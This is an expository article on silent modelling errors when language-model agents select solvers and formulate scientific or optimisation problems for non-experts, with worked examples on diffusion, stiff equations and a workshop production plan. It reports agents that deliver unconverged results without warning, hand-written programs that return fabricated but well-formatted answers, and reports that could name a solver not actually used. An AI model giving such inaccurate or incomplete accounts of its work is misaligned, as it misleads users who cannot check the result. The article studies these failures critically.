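# Silent modelling errors when LLM agents choose and chain scientific tools for non-experts

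## What these agents do and what a silent modelling error is

Scientists and engineers answer many questions by computing instead of measuring, such as how fast lithium moves through a battery fluid, whether a bracket will bend, or which delivery plan costs least. This requires a solver, which is software that computes the solution of a stated mathematical problem, and someone to state the problem. A language-model agent can now do much of the work of stating it. The agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools, and uses their output to choose the next step. A tool is any program or database the agent can call. A wrapper is the code that presents a tool to the agent and determines which of the tool's inputs and outputs the agent can access. The user types a request in ordinary language and gets back a number, perhaps a plot, and some paragraphs of explanation.

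Agents already run professional software this way. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, list systems that drive OpenFOAM for fluid flow, MOOSE for coupled physics and several finite-element codes. Their own agent, JutulGPT, builds models for an oil reservoir simulator. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) adds geomechanics and nuclear reactor cooling. Among commercial vendors, Neural Concept describes agents that take a part from design software (CATIA, NX) through meshing to the Abaqus solver in *MCP Bridge* (2026), a product announcement from October, and MathWorks connects agents to MATLAB and Simulink. Neural Concept expects trained engineers to set the goal and validate the results, and Mitchell (2026), in *MathWorks launches open-source tools for MATLAB AI agents*, reports the same division of labour at MathWorks. A user without that training can type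 the same request into the same kind of system, with nobody to validate the results.

### One request, from the user's words to the report

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, tested a system called Paimon on a request for a "quick" molecular-dynamics run, a simulation that moves every atom in tiny time steps under computed forces. The user wants the diffusion coefficient of lithium, which measures how fast the ions wander, in a lithium salt solution at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The user specifies the salt concentration, the solvent and the force model, SevenNet-0, and needs only one run.

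An expert reading that request would probably first ask what the number is for, because no later step corrects a request for the wrong quantity. Someone comparing battery fluids, for example, may actually need the conductivity, which also depends on how the negative ions move.

The agent must then choose a method. The user has specified the force model, SevenNet-0, a machine-learned approximation to quantum-mechanical forces, but not whether to add a correction for the weak attraction between molecules. The published procedure for this liquid includes the correction, while the procedure for a solid electrolyte, Paimon's other test case, uses the same force model without it. An expert would also want to know whether anyone has tested the force model on similar liquids, and whether a run of about a nanosecond lets the ions travel far enough to count as diffusing. Paimon takes such decisions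 from a written procedure that the researchers based on a published study. An agent without one relies on what the language model learned in training or on the software's defaults.

The formulation is the mathematical statement of the problem: variables, equations or constraints, objective, boundary conditions, units and parameters. Here it includes the number of molecules of each kind, the size of the box, the atomic masses and the time step. Paimon has to reconcile the user's concentration with a target of 950 to 1,150 atoms. An expert would check the count, the units and the starting density. *Reliability by Architecture* describes errors that can occur in the formulation even when every entry is legal, such as a permitted material in the wrong region or an operating schedule that differs from the one the user asked for.

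Next the agent runs a workflow, a sequence of tool calls in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. One program packs the molecules into the box. The simulator LAMMPS then runs for a nanosecond with the hydrogen atoms set to the mass of tritium, because heavier atoms vibrate more slowly and allow a longer time step. It restores the ordinary mass and runs for another 0.4 nanoseconds. An analysis tool picks the snapshot whose density is closest to the recent average, and LAMMPS starts the production run from there. An expert would open the scripts to check that the mass was restored and that the snapshot came from the right part of the right file.

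The agent calculates the diffusion coefficient D from the mean-squared displacement (MSD), the average squared distance the lithium ions have moved after time t. For ordinary diffusion in three dimensions, MSD ≈ 6Dt, so the agent fits a straight line to the MSD over time and divides its slope by six. If the fit's R² is below 0.97, the written procedure calls for another nanosecond of simulation. An expert would look at the plot to see whether the MSD rises in a straight line, check the units, and compare D with published values.

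The last step is the written report, which the same agent handled in three different ways. In seven of Paimon's 30 full runs with GPT-5 as the coordinating model, the first fit fell slightly short of the threshold. The agent extended the simulation in three of these runs, reported the unconverged number with a warning and advised a longer run in another three, and reported the number without a warning in one. Park and colleagues suspect that the word "quick" contributed, since the agent cited it. Even without the warning, a specialist who knew the procedure would have asked for the fit quality, but a non-expert would have had no reason to.

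### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the result and whether anyone can notice them. A benign error is a small departure that leaves the physics sound. A loud error is easy to notice, as when an invalid command crashes the run, or when the agent sets 3,000 K instead of 300 K and gets obviously unphysical output. With a silent error, the run completes and the data look plausible but don't mean what the user thinks.

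Small differences in a simulation's time step can separate a harmless error from a silent one or a crash. Suppose the instructions call for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). With steps of 1 femtosecond, the simulation only takes longer. With 3, it runs to the end without an error message but corrupts the thermodynamics. Steps of 10 are a larger mistake but a safer one, because the simulation crashes at once and the user can see that something is wrong.

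The same paper also tested script-writing. An agent running on GPT-5-mini had to write scripts to record the displacement of lithium ions. All the scripts were syntactically correct, but 99 of 100 were wrong. All 99 misused the same option, which subtracts the drift of the selected atoms' centre of mass. The selection contained only the lithium, but the analysis needed the centre of mass of the whole liquid. The instructions had also asked for the removal of the system's overall momentum, and the agent apparently confused the two corrections.

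Of the 30 full Paimon runs, 22 had no errors, four had benign ones and four had silent ones. None failed loudly, so every harmful error in that set reached the user as an ordinary-looking answer. The sample is small and covers a single type of calculation.

Whether a result in the middle category is "obviously unphysical" depends on the reader's expertise. In a comparison test, the researchers counted a diffusion coefficient with a botched unit conversion as a loud failure because they could see that the value was absurd, but someone unfamiliar with diffusion coefficients could not. Non-experts can dependably notice only the failures that the software signals by crashing, rejecting an input or failing to converge, so the other failures an expert would call loud are silent for them in practice.

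### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished between verifying a computation and validating it. Ansys' *Verification & Validation*, a page in the manual of a commercial solver, defines verification as "Solving the equations right" and validation as "Solving the right equations". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines them more carefully. Verification is determining how far a model complies with its specifications, including the mathematical model behind it, and validation is determining how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". A model that is valid for one question can therefore be useless for another.

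A solver's status message concerns only verification and doesn't show whether the model fits what the user asked. "Optimal" means that, within a tolerance, no choice of the variables allowed by the constraints as written gives a better value of the objective. If the agent forgot a constraint, the model can still be feasible and the solver can still report "optimal". "Converged" means that the remaining imbalance in the equations has fallen below a set threshold.

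Even for verification, the status message is only part of the evidence. Roy's encyclopedia entry *Verification* defines the aim as closeness to the exact solution of the mathematical model, and a simulation can converge on a mesh too coarse to come close. In *Verification & Validation* (2021), a discussion published by the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, the verification specialist William Oberkampf distinguishes testing the code against known solutions from estimating the numerical error in a particular solution. The 3-femtosecond step is a failure of the second task. The lithium scripts also fail verification, since they compute something other than what the procedure specifies. Silent modelling errors can be failures of either verification or validation, and the status message does not reveal either kind.

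JutulGPT is a clear example of how a modelling error can get past validation, because its simulator is strict. A run finishes only if mass is conserved within tolerance and the nonlinear equations have converged, which Lie and colleagues rightly call a stronger test than the absence of a crash. They had the agent, running on GPT-5.2, build a reservoir model and write a technical report on it, then asked a fresh agent to rebuild the model from the report alone. In the first model, the fluids were compressible because the agent's code used a default that nobody had chosen and that was missing from the log of assumptions. The report therefore left it out, and the second agent set the compressibility to zero. Both models ran to completion with the equations properly solved, but in one, water and oil mixed in a ragged pattern, while in the other, the denser water slid under the oil along the bottom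 layer.

People do this too. Lie and colleagues point to a benchmark exercise on carbon dioxide storage in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description, and unreported setup choices mattered at least as much as reported ones. Agents seem to add a readiness to stop once the software runs without error or converges. In *SimulCost* (2026), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B among other models, specialists who read the logs found that models treated convergence as the only criterion of success and passed over physical anomalies. *PRBench* (2026) describes an electrodynamics task in which OpenAI's Codex wrote scripts that ran without error but produced no output. Agents in that study seldom traced such an anomaly to its cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B are well behind the models available in late 2026, so these findings are better evidence of what kind of mistake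 agents make than of how often they make it now.

### Three kinds of user

The expert knows both the subject and the method, and can make all the checks described above. In the NASA technical memorandum *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)*, Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian (2026) say that experts apply the constraints of their field, check intermediate outputs and recognise when a task is outside the range where the model is reliable. Novices more often leave constraints unstated or accept a fluent wrong answer. The memorandum takes this contrast from earlier work and does not measure it.

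The expert in another field is a harder case. A battery chemist who has never run molecular dynamics can confirm the salt, the concentration and the temperature, and will notice a diffusion coefficient that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. But the chemist will miss a 30 per cent error from a misused option, because they have no reason to open the script and would not recognise the option. Modern packages make it easy to end up in this position. In the NAFEMS discussion, Oberkampf gives the example of switching a material from an elastic to a plastic model, where one click replaces the mathematical model and all its assumptions. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) makes the same point about a newcomer who builds a coupled model of heat, flow and chemical reactions, where each choice can run without error and still implement the wrong physics.

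Another kind of user has a practical question, such as a clinic manager who wants a staff rota. The manager cannot read the formulation and does not know what a good optimum looks like, but knows things that an optimisation specialist does not, such as that two of the nurses share a car. This knowledge is necessary for validation. The manager can use it to check the finished rota against a real week, and to check the assumptions if the agent states them in everyday terms. With the lithium request, by contrast, a lay reader can check little beyond whether the report concerns the right liquid at the right temperature.

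Another participant in the NAFEMS discussion, Alexander Karl, reminded engineers that they, not the software company, are responsible for their simulation results. The second and third kinds of user have this responsibility but lack the means to fulfil it.

### Why a benchmark score says little about one result

Benchmarks catch silent errors by comparing outputs with reference answers, which are results known to be correct. In one of Paimon's test set-ups, the final gate accepted a diffusion coefficient only if it matched a precomputed value almost exactly. A real user has no such value, because finding it is the reason to run the simulation.

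So a score gives the share of right answers over a set of tasks, while the user wants to know whether one answer is right. In the comparison test mentioned earlier, Park and colleagues gave the lithium task 30 times to a single GPT-5 agent holding all the tools and instructions. Seventeen runs passed, one failed loudly and 12 failed silently. They note that this was not the best a single agent could do. Of the 29 plausible reports, 12 (about 41 per cent) were wrong, and nothing on the page showed which. That figure is for one task, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a question the benchmark never contained.

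Average accuracy also hides how failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a disastrous one. The paper's consistency measure captures the first difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. An agent that always solves nine tasks and never solves the tenth scores 1, while one that solves each of the ten tasks nine times in ten scores 0.64. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but a user could learn which requests to avoid only with the first agent.

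A user can rely on the agent's own confidence only if it tracks success, and testing whether it does again requires reference answers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues for measuring how well confidence tracks success, along with consistency, separately from accuracy once benchmark accuracy no longer distinguishes agents, and does so for five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

A reference answer also covers only the quantities someone thought to include. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) used the agent CMBAgent, with its default mix of models, to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, from supernova data. Supernova brightness alone cannot determine the Hubble constant, because a different value shifts every data point by the same amount, as would a different intrinsic brightness of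 the supernovae. The prompt asked for both numbers anyway, as a naive user might (the paper's main text treats the Hubble constant as the agent's addition, but the prompt printed in its appendix requests it). Four of five runs finished, and all four reported a Hubble constant as a measurement. According to Rawat and Flek, it reflected only the range the agent had allowed in advance, from 50 to 90. The task still scored 0.97 out of 1 because the reference table listed only the dark-energy share.

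## How an agent chooses a solver or method

In the lithium example, a written procedure specified most of the method, but few requests come with one. A user who wants to know how a spring settles, or which rota costs least, does not usually name a method. The agent has to choose among several solvers that will accept the problem and return a number.

### What the choice rests on

The language model learns about a wide range of methods in training, but it favours the ones people write about most, which may not suit the problem. Tool descriptions, documentation and trial runs can correct this bias.

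A tool description lists the methods an agent can use, and a strict wrapper rejects any others. In *Agentic Optimization*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) gave their agents a tool with named fields for the algorithm, its settings and the computing budget. If a call names an unknown algorithm or an out-of-range value, the software rejects it and returns an error message. It gives no warning when the choices are valid but unsuited to the problem.

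In *AutoPDE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much documentation and trial runs help an agent that solves partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or velocity vary over space and time. Before writing code, the agent records the type of equation, looks up a plain-text guide to that type and commits in writing to a method. It then runs trial calculations that need little computing and adjusts the mesh and tolerances. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full agent passed 48.6 per cent of 107 benchmark problems. To pass, the program had to run, finish in time and be accurate enough. The agent passed 14.0 per cent without the guides and the written commitment, 37.4 per cent without the trial runs, and 39.3 per cent without the initial analysis.

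Good reference text therefore helped much more than experimenting. Even the gain from trial runs may be overstated, because the prompt for some of the benchmark's problems includes the exact solution, which lets the agent measure its own error. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes agents that shortlist several schemes, test them on coarse and then finer meshes, and choose by the solution error or by the residual, which measures how nearly the result satisfies the equations. A real user has only the residual, which helps only with verification.

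Agents can also write the documentation. In *OPTSKILLS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried several solvers on each training problem, compared the results with known answers, and stored what worked and what went wrong as a guide for similar problems. The agent needs known answers only while it builds these guides, so a later user can benefit without a known answer, provided the agent recognises which stored type the new problem belongs to.

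### Algorithm selection, an older problem

Computer scientists have studied the choice of method since 1976, when John Rice gave the algorithm selection problem its standard form. *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (Xia, Ansótegui and Szeider, 2026) describes the problem in terms of a portfolio of algorithms, a collection of problem instances, a performance measure PM and a limited budget. Each instance i has a list of numerical features, φ(i). For a delivery problem, these might include the number of customers and how tightly they cluster. A selector S learns from past runs which algorithm to use for which features, to maximize total performance, the sum of PM(S(φ(i)), i) over all instances.

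The most an agent can gain by choosing a solver for each instance is the gap between the single best solver, the one algorithm that does best overall, and the virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that always picks the winner. Xia and colleagues ran five solvers for up to 20 minutes per instance. The single best solver was the right choice on 79.5 per cent of the vehicle-routing instances but only 49.0 per cent of the car-sequencing ones (ordering cars on an assembly line). Choosing by each instance's features added 6.3 percentage points for vehicle routing and up to 15.0 for car sequencing. A language model, o4-mini, wrote the programs that computed the features, and a conventional statistical model trained on measured runs chose the solver.

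An agent handling a one-off request has no such record of runs and no trustworthy measure of performance. In this experiment all five solvers received the same model of the problem, so a poor choice took longer or gave a worse solution at the deadline. If the choice of method changes the answer itself, ranking methods by speed can put the wrong one first.

### Explicit and implicit Euler

Take the equation y′ = −1000y, starting from y = 1. The exact solution, e^(−1000t), falls almost to zero within a hundredth of a unit of time. Explicit Euler, the simplest numerical method, steps forward by a time h using the slope at the current point:

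yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − 1000h·yₙ = (1 − 1000h)·yₙ

The computed values shrink towards zero only if the factor 1 − 1000h lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 0.002. With h = 0.003 the factor is −2, so the values double in size and change sign at each step (1, −2, 4, −8). After 1,024 steps they are too large for double-precision arithmetic. Even a user who knows nothing about numerical methods would see that something had gone wrong.

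Equations like this one are called stiff because part of the solution decays very fast, and an explicit method must take tiny steps to stay stable. The usual remedy is an implicit method, such as implicit Euler, which uses the slope at the end of the step. This gives yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − 1000h·yₙ₊₁, or yₙ₊₁ = yₙ/(1 + 1000h), so the values shrink for every positive h.

The same remedy does damage elsewhere. The equation y″ = −y describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which should swing for ever. With v for the velocity, implicit Euler gives

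yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h·vₙ₊₁ and vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h·yₙ₊₁

Solving for the old values, squaring them and adding the squares gives yₙ² + vₙ² = (1 + h²)(yₙ₊₁² + vₙ₊₁²). The sum y² + v² is the square of the amplitude, so each step divides the amplitude by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the amplitude by about 0.995, and after 100 steps, or roughly one and a half swings, 61 per cent of it is left.

The plot shows a smooth, gently fading wave, almost identical to the solution of y″ = −y − 0.1y′, which describes a spring with friction and whose amplitude has also fallen to 61 per cent by then. Someone who asked how quickly the weight comes to rest would get a plausible answer, even though a weight on a frictionless spring never does. Repeating the run with a smaller step reveals the error, but a user has to know to ask for this. Over the same period, 78 per cent of the amplitude remains with h =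 0.05 and 95 per cent with h = 0.01.

Library routines usually adjust the step size to keep an estimated error within a tolerance, which makes both failures rarer. An adaptive explicit method on a stiff equation tends to run slowly, taking many tiny steps, instead of diverging.

### Can models tell a stiff equation from a non-stiff one?

*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested solver choice with trick questions. The equations contain large coefficients that make them look stiff, but these multiply expressions that cancel, such as sin(t + π/2) − cos t, so the correct choice is always an explicit method. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 21.7 per cent of the trigonometric questions. With a prompt that told it to simplify first and gave numerical thresholds for stiffness, it got them all right. The largest Qwen3 model tested, with 235 billion parameters, went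 from 89.1 to 97.8 per cent.

A non-expert could not have written the better prompt, although someone building a wrapper could include it for every user. Since "explicit" is always the correct answer in this test, a model that always answered "explicit" would score 100 per cent. The mistake being tested is also fairly harmless, because an implicit library method with error control mostly just wastes time on a non-stiff equation.

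The paper's other test is closer to ordinary use. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 word problems with code to solve them, and the researchers kept only problems whose code came within 1 per cent of the exact solution, which probably removed many of the harder cases. They held back 100 problems for testing and trained small models on the rest. Before training, the smallest Qwen3 model produced 27 programs that ran, 17 accurate and 10 inaccurate. After training, 97 ran, 85 accurate and 12 inaccurate. For Llama2-7B, the number of programs that ran but were inaccurate rose from 11 to 13. Training made both models far more useful and nearly eliminated crashes, but silent failures rose slightly.

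Much stronger models have since attempted harder equations. In *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, Chen and Yin (2026) asked agents to write their own integrators for biological reaction networks, which are often stiff, without library solvers. GPT-5.5's integrator passed on 70.1 per cent of 117 unseen networks, Claude Sonnet 5's on 94.0 per cent and Qwen3.8-2.4T's on 98.3 per cent. Each agent had to find a scheme that could cope with stiffness, although the test does not directly measure the choice among existing solvers. The failures include runs that did not converge or went over budget as well as inaccurate ones, so the share of silent failures is unknown.

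Giving the models a diagnosis of each integrator's weaknesses and suitable methods from the literature raised the three pass rates to 90.6, 100 and 99.2 per cent. Simply asking the models to improve their own solvers was much less effective. Across the stiff equations and two power-grid tasks, the error fell in four of nine comparisons and rose in five. Chen and Yin's explanation is that the cause of poor performance is rarely clear from the performance alone.

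### Agents that configure optimisation algorithms

Engineers often want several things at once, such as a car body that is both light and safe. Evolutionary algorithms repeatedly select and vary a population of designs, then return a set of good compromises. Mashak and Schrum tested whether agents could choose among four such algorithms from a written description of the problem, with no earlier runs to learn from. The agents also chose the population size, how to handle constraints and how to divide the budget. Mashak and Schrum ran each agent ten times on each of four engineering problems, and ran each algorithm 30 times on its own with default settings. The main score was hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the returned designs cover.

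On the combined scores, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5 122B did at least as well as every fixed algorithm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored below SMS-EMOA, the best fixed algorithm. Claude used NSGA-II, the conventional choice in engineering, in every run on all four problems, although it was not the best algorithm for any of them. Mashak and Schrum presume that the model learned this preference from the engineering literature.

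Choosing a good algorithm was only part of the successful agents' advantage. On the car problem, Qwen used SMS-EMOA in all ten runs and beat the same algorithm at its default settings, while the other four agents did worse than the default. Qwen mostly chose a population of 50 instead of 100, which allows twice as many generations for the same budget. Since nobody had tuned the fixed algorithms, the experiment cannot separate the effect of good selection from the effect of good settings. On a fifth task, designing molecules to bind a coronavirus enzyme, starting from known active compounds helped more than any choice of algorithm.

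An agent that chooses a poor solver or method still returns legitimate designs, but they are worse than the available alternatives. An engineer who runs the agent once has nothing to compare them with.

### Using an existing solver or writing a search by hand

For problems such as scheduling and packing, an agent can state the constraints and hand them to a solver, or it can write its own search program. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) compared these approaches on 100 problems with 4,577 instances. In one condition, the models wrote a complete search in plain Python. In the other two, they stated the problem for the same OR-Tools solver, either through its Python interface or in MiniZinc, a language for describing constraints. Each program had 256 seconds per instance, and a reference checker tested its answer.

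| Approach | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written Python search | 63.4% correct; 18.8% of answers wrong | 60.6%; 14.4% | 29.1%; 39.1% |
| OR-Tools through Python | 70.2%; 10.7% | 71.6%; 12.2% | 43.9%; 16.1% |
| OR-Tools through MiniZinc | 52.2%; 7.6% | 54.4%; 7.5% | 30.0%; 11.2% |

The first figure in each cell is the share of all instances solved correctly, and the second is the share of returned answers that the checker rejected. OR-Tools through Python solved the most instances with every model. MiniZinc gave fewer answers, but a smaller share of them were wrong. A non-expert might reasonably prefer MiniZinc, since a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

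Hand-written searches can also fail by returning a made-up answer instead of visibly running out of time. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program for fitting squares into a larger square that stopped searching on big instances and returned every square stacked in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2 ended a chessboard search with a fallback path and the comment "hope for the best". Both outputs had the required format, so a later tool would accept them.

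The researchers also had to forbid the models from combining the approaches. Without that rule, some programs called OR-Tools but passed hard instances to a home-made Python search when the call failed. In ordinary use there may be no such rule, and a report could then name a respected solver when the results came from a different method.

Wang and colleagues examined 750 of the rejected OR-Tools answers and attributed all of them to the translation from words into constraints. Some of these may not be modelling errors. About 36 per cent involved output conventions that the description had left open, such as how to mark a patient with no match in a kidney exchange, and a human reader might have understood the answer. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the share of answers that would mislead a user.

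The paper's "heuristic trap" appears when the prompt also asks for speed. In one printing problem, the aim was to use as few pressings as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex let the solver do the minimising when the prompt asked only for a correct program, and it got every instance right. When the prompt also asked for efficiency, the model wrote its own search around the solver and limited how far each design could be overproduced, without proving that the limit was safe. On some instances the best plan exceeded the limit, so the program excluded it, and the share of correct answers fell to 43 per cent.

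Median speed gains were small, between 3 and 12 per cent. The average harm depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's correctness with OR-Tools through Python fell from 43.9 to 36.5 per cent, while the figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by less than four points in either direction. Wang and colleagues recommend that models state the problem and leave the search to the solver, with a separate check on any shortcut the model adds. For the two stronger models, individual failures like the printing problem support this advice more than the averages do.

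### Choices that no error message can correct

Some choices of method are choices between theories, and the software can work equally well whichever theory is chosen. Density functional theory, for example, calculates the properties of materials from their electron density. One term in the theory, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact form that anyone can compute with, so researchers choose from many approximations.

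The best functional for a density functional theory calculation depends on the material. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (Aouina, Tancogne-Dejean and Botti, 2026) compares functionals against more accurate calculations. Certain combinations were nearly exact for silicon and table salt, but copper needed others, and several functionals from the 1990s beat many modern ones. An agent that always picks the most popular or newest functional will sometimes be wrong without any sign of it in the output.

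Checking the calculation carefully does not solve this. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 perform these calculations and Claude Opus 4.8 judges the settings. When asked where a carbon monoxide molecule binds most stably on a platinum surface, the system completed all 26 essential steps, and its energies agreed with a human expert's to within 0.002 electronvolts. It placed the molecule in a hollow between platinum atoms, but experiments find it on top of a single atom.

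The preference for the hollow was 0.108 electronvolts with one common functional and 0.318 with another. A third calculation used a family of functionals to estimate the uncertainty and gave 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.01. That small standard deviation shows only how closely the members of the family agree with each other, and they share the same error. A non-expert would naturally read it as near-certainty about the molecule. The DREAMS paper concludes that functionals of this class are unlikely to match the experiments fully.

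The choice of a statistical test can go wrong in the same way. Suppose five patients have blood pressures of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 before a treatment and 115, 126, 134, 146 and 154 afterwards. Every patient's pressure fell by 4 to 6 points. A paired t-test, which uses the change in each patient, gives a p-value below 0.001. An unpaired t-test treats the two lists as different groups of people, so the large differences between patients hide the improvement, and it gives a t of about 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.6. Both tests run without an error, so the agent could report a clear effect or no clear effect depending on which it chose. It can't tell from the ten numbers alone that they come from the same five people. Like the clinic manager with the rota, the user knows this and can correct the mistake if the agent states its assumption.

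### What makes a wrong choice loud

A wrong choice tends to cause an obvious failure when the method can't work without the missing condition. Dong and colleagues give the example of conjugate gradients, a standard way to solve large systems of linear equations. It works rather like walking downhill to the bottom of a bowl, and the bowl exists only if the system is positive definite. In the Helmholtz equation for waves, −Δu − k²u = f, the term −k²u can turn the bowl into a saddle. The method then diverges because a saddle has no bottom.

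Their other example is a silent error in simulating a slotted disk, which makes one full turn and should end up exactly as it began. A simple "upwind" scheme blurs the disk on the way, as if the material had diffused. Like the spring's false damping, this numerical error looks like a real physical process. Refining the mesh from 96 to 256 cells per side made the run take about 18 times as long and reduced the relative error only from 1.19 to 0.95, whereas a better scheme reached 0.46 on the coarse mesh. Repeating the run at higher resolution exposed the spring's false damping, but it helps less here because a user could mistake such slow improvement for a settled answer.

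Benchmarks that check accuracy separately from execution give a rough estimate of how often programs run but produce inaccurate results. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) requires a program to run, then to be accurate, then to be fast enough. Dong and colleagues found that on 191 problems from this benchmark, a general coding agent using GPT 5.1 produced 118 programs that ran to completion, but 45 of them failed the accuracy or speed check. Some of the 45 were accurate but too slow, so fewer than 45 were inaccurate.

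An agent's repairs also affect which errors reach the user. When a method crashes or times out, the agent sees the message and tries something else, so the more persistently it retries until something runs, the larger the share of its remaining errors that are silent. In the study of hand-written searches, the models received feedback only on such failures, so a program that left out a constraint could pass every round of repair.

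## How an optimisation model can be wrong and still solve

When OR-Tools gave wrong answers in the comparison with hand-written searches, the errors came from translating words into constraints. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how this happens.

### Lamps, clocks and a contract

A workshop makes lamps and clocks. A lamp earns $40 and takes two hours of machine time, and a clock earns $30 and takes one hour. The workshop has 100 machine hours a week, its van holds 80 pieces, and a contract requires at least 30 lamps a week. The owner asks an agent for the most profitable plan.

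The variables are the quantities the solver is free to choose, here a lamps and b clocks. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and the constraints are the conditions a plan has to meet:

maximise 40a + 30b, subject to

- 2a + b ≤ 100 (machine hours)
- a + b ≤ 80 (the van)
- a ≥ 30 (the contract)
- b ≥ 0

A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint, and optimal if no other feasible plan earns more. The right answer is 30 lamps and 40 clocks, for $2,400. Clocks earn more per machine hour, so the workshop makes only the lamps it has promised and spends the other 40 hours on clocks. One line of algebra proves that no plan does better:

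40a + 30b = 30(2a + b) − 20a ≤ 30 × 100 − 20 × 30 = 2,400

Now suppose the agent leaves out the contract. The solver returns 20 lamps and 60 clocks, for $2,600, with an equally sound proof:

40a + 30b = 10(2a + b) + 20(a + b) ≤ 10 × 100 + 20 × 80 = 2,600

"Optimal" is correct for both programs as written, but the owner receives a plan that looks $200 better than the right one and falls ten lamps short of the contract. Removing a constraint can never lower the best profit, because every feasible plan stays feasible and new ones may become feasible. A user who asks twice and keeps the more profitable plan will therefore tend to keep the one from the program with the missing constraint.

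### What each mistake does to the answer

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts modelling errors into 83 types in four families: 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the implementation, meaning the translation of the mathematics into code. Several of these types apply to the workshop, and the solver reports "optimal" in every row below.

| Mistake | Family | Lamps, clocks | Reported profit | What is wrong with the plan |
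|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract left out | Constraint | 20, 60 | $2,600 | Ten lamps short |
| Contract reversed (a ≤ 30) | Constraint | 20, 60 | $2,600 | Ten lamps short |
| Machine limit reversed (2a + b ≥ 100) | Constraint | 80, 0 | $3,200 | Needs 160 machine hours |
| Machine limit in minutes (2a + b ≤ 6,000) | Constraint | 80, 0 | $3,200 | Needs 160 machine hours |
| Minimise instead of maximise | Objective | 30, 0 | $1,200 | Earns half of what it could |
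| Contract in the written model but not in the code | Implementation | 20, 60 | $2,600 | Ten lamps short |

Whether a reversed inequality is silent depends on the other constraints. If the agent reverses the van's limit to a + b ≥ 80, the machine hours allow at most 20 lamps, which contradicts the contract, and the solver reports that no feasible plan exists. The same is true of unit errors. A machine limit in minutes with production times in hours is so loose that it has no effect, so the error is silent. With the opposite error, 120a + 60b ≤ 100, the solver finds no feasible plan, because the contract's 30 lamps alone take 3,600 minutes.

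The wrong objective sense gives a plausible result here only because of the contract. The solver returns exactly the promised number of lamps, which could pass for a cautious recommendation. Without the contract, it would return a plan to make nothing, and any owner would notice that.

In other errors, the objective has the right direction but measures the wrong quantity. *VeriSimpl* (2026) documents a model that left raw material costs out of the objective, so the solver maximised an overstated profit. Suppose the workshop's lamps sell for $100 and use $60 of materials each, while its clocks sell for $40 and use $10. If the model leaves out material costs, the solver chooses 50 lamps and no clocks and reports a profit of $5,000. The true profit is $2,000, less than the $2,400 the workshop could have earned.

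An agent can also turn a rule into a preference by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, which Li and colleagues call softening a hard constraint. Replacing one lamp with two clocks gains the workshop $20, so with any penalty below $20 per missing lamp, the optimal plan breaks the contract. Someone skimming the formulation would still find the contract in it.

Treating quantities that must be whole numbers as continuous does no harm in the original problem, because the best plan is already whole. But suppose clocks sell only in cartons of 12. A model that allows fractions of a carton returns 30 lamps and 3⅓ cartons. Rounding up to four cartons would take 108 machine hours, more than are available, and rounding down to three leaves a profit of $2,280. Rounding misses the best plan with whole cartons, which is 32 lamps and three cartons, for a profit of $2,360. If the agent rounds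 before it writes the report, the owner never sees the fraction that might have alerted them to the error.

A non-expert can catch some errors by checking the agent's assumptions, but not the one in the last row of the table. If the agent lists its assumptions in everyday terms, the owner will see the contract there, but the code never passes it to the solver. Similar errors include a loop that covers only some of the products and a report that gives a result from an earlier run. The code can also match the mathematics when both are wrong. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that needed 5B ≥ 2A but had 5B ≤ 2A in both the mathematics and the code, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

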